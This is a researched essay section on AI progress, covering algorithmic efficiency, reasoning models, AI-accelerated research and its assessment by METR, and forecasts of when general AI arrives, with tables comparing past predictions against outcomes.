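These estimates treat compute and algorithms as separate, but some methods help more on larger machines. In chess, each extra ply of search multiplied the work by six before pruning and by about two after it. Pruning would therefore reduce the work by a factor of 3^4, or 81, at four plies and by more than 500,000 at 12.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect in language models by training small ones with old and new methods. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most other changes saved about the same proportion of compute at every size they tested.

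Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better division of compute between larger models and more text, which researchers adopted after 2022, contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed only about 2.6. Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so these figures rest on a very long extrapolation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) instead attributes most algorithmic progress to many small improvements.

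How fast time horizons would grow without more compute depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by about four. If compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, horizons would still double about every seven and a half months. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that the gains Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale come to only about 9% a year. At that rate, horizons would grow by about 6% a year and take more than twelve years to double.

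The slow case looks too pessimistic. It covers pretraining up to 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which produced much of the later progress. The Claude models of 2026 also improved enormously with fairly little growth in training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large computers because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for different methods.

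### Thinking for longer

Until 2024, language models mostly answered straight away, and developers improved them by spending more on training. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before answering, and developers use reinforcement learning to make those steps more useful.

A model with 100 billion active parameters does about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token. A 500-token answer takes 10^14 FLOP, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning take 10^16, a hundred times as much. Even the larger amount is only about ten seconds of a human brain's work by Carlsmith's central estimate.

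Reasoning models sped up progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Every model that advanced the frontier in their data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. GPT-4o and o1 had about the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on the capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Some of that gap comes from extra training and some from longer answers, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

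Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The acceleration may be much weaker in other areas.

A compute threshold for general AI therefore has to specify how long the system may run, as the threshold for chess did. A model that needs a day of expensive computing to match an hour of human work may be good enough for proving a famous theorem but too slow and expensive for answering the telephone.

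### Compute for finding better methods

Laboratories also need compute to discover algorithms, because they have to train models to find out which ideas work. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Hanson raised the same issue, the cost of experiments, in 1998.

The question has become more urgent because AI now does some of the research. METR examined Anthropic's work in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check these conclusions very well, because METR's *Independent Assessment of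 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Tom Davidson, who revised Cotra's model in 2023, took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Research has already sped up about twofold without running short of compute, which rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. But a shortage could still appear later, especially if the best new algorithms work only at scales nobody has reached, and hardware would then limit the pace of progress again.

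### Current forecasts

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives one of the earliest dates. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported his estimate in November 2026. Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he had already given 2028 as the mean of his forecast for human-level AI.

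Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). His standard is higher than Legg's because it requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. Most people would fail that test, so a system could meet Legg's definition years before it met Hassabis's.

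The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. The group presented this as the most likely course of events, though its median dates were later. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the group relies heavily on METR's measurements, which it called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites the group's estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the scenario would end between spring 2028 and early 2029.

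*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

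| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Change as large as the Industrial Revolution | Median about 2050 | Training compute |
| Legg, 2026 | Typical human mental abilities | 65% before 2028 | Judgement |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Full range of human mental abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Judgement |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | AI far beyond people | End of 2027, as the most likely date | Measured ability, with a model of AI research |
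| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation | Medians 2047 and 2050 | Panel's judgement |

The word "every" explains part of the twenty-year gap. A model could surpass lawyers, programmers and accountants in 2028 and still miss the milestone for years because of one occupation that depends on long relationships or has few written records. The panel also answered before METR's November report and AI's most famous mathematical results that autumn.

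### How recent forecasts did

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that almost everybody had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When leaders said something would happen in six months, it generally took six to 18 months.

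| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

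The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Fully checking the solution could take several years, but if it is correct, it came about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

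Todd attributes some of the errors to misread test scores. Under the Elo formula, a rise from 2% to 4% is a gain of about 124 points, nearly as much as a rise from 10% to 20%, even though it looks tiny. Forecasters who expected the next gain to be another two percentage points were bound to be surprised. Many had also assumed that the faster progress after 2024 would slow to the earlier rate.

This is only a moderately good reason to distrust the panel's late dates. Todd mostly scored short-range forecasts of tests that laboratories were trying hard to beat, while the panel was asked about every kind of office work. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Someone who predicted every test score correctly could still have greatly overestimated how much the economy would change by late 2026.
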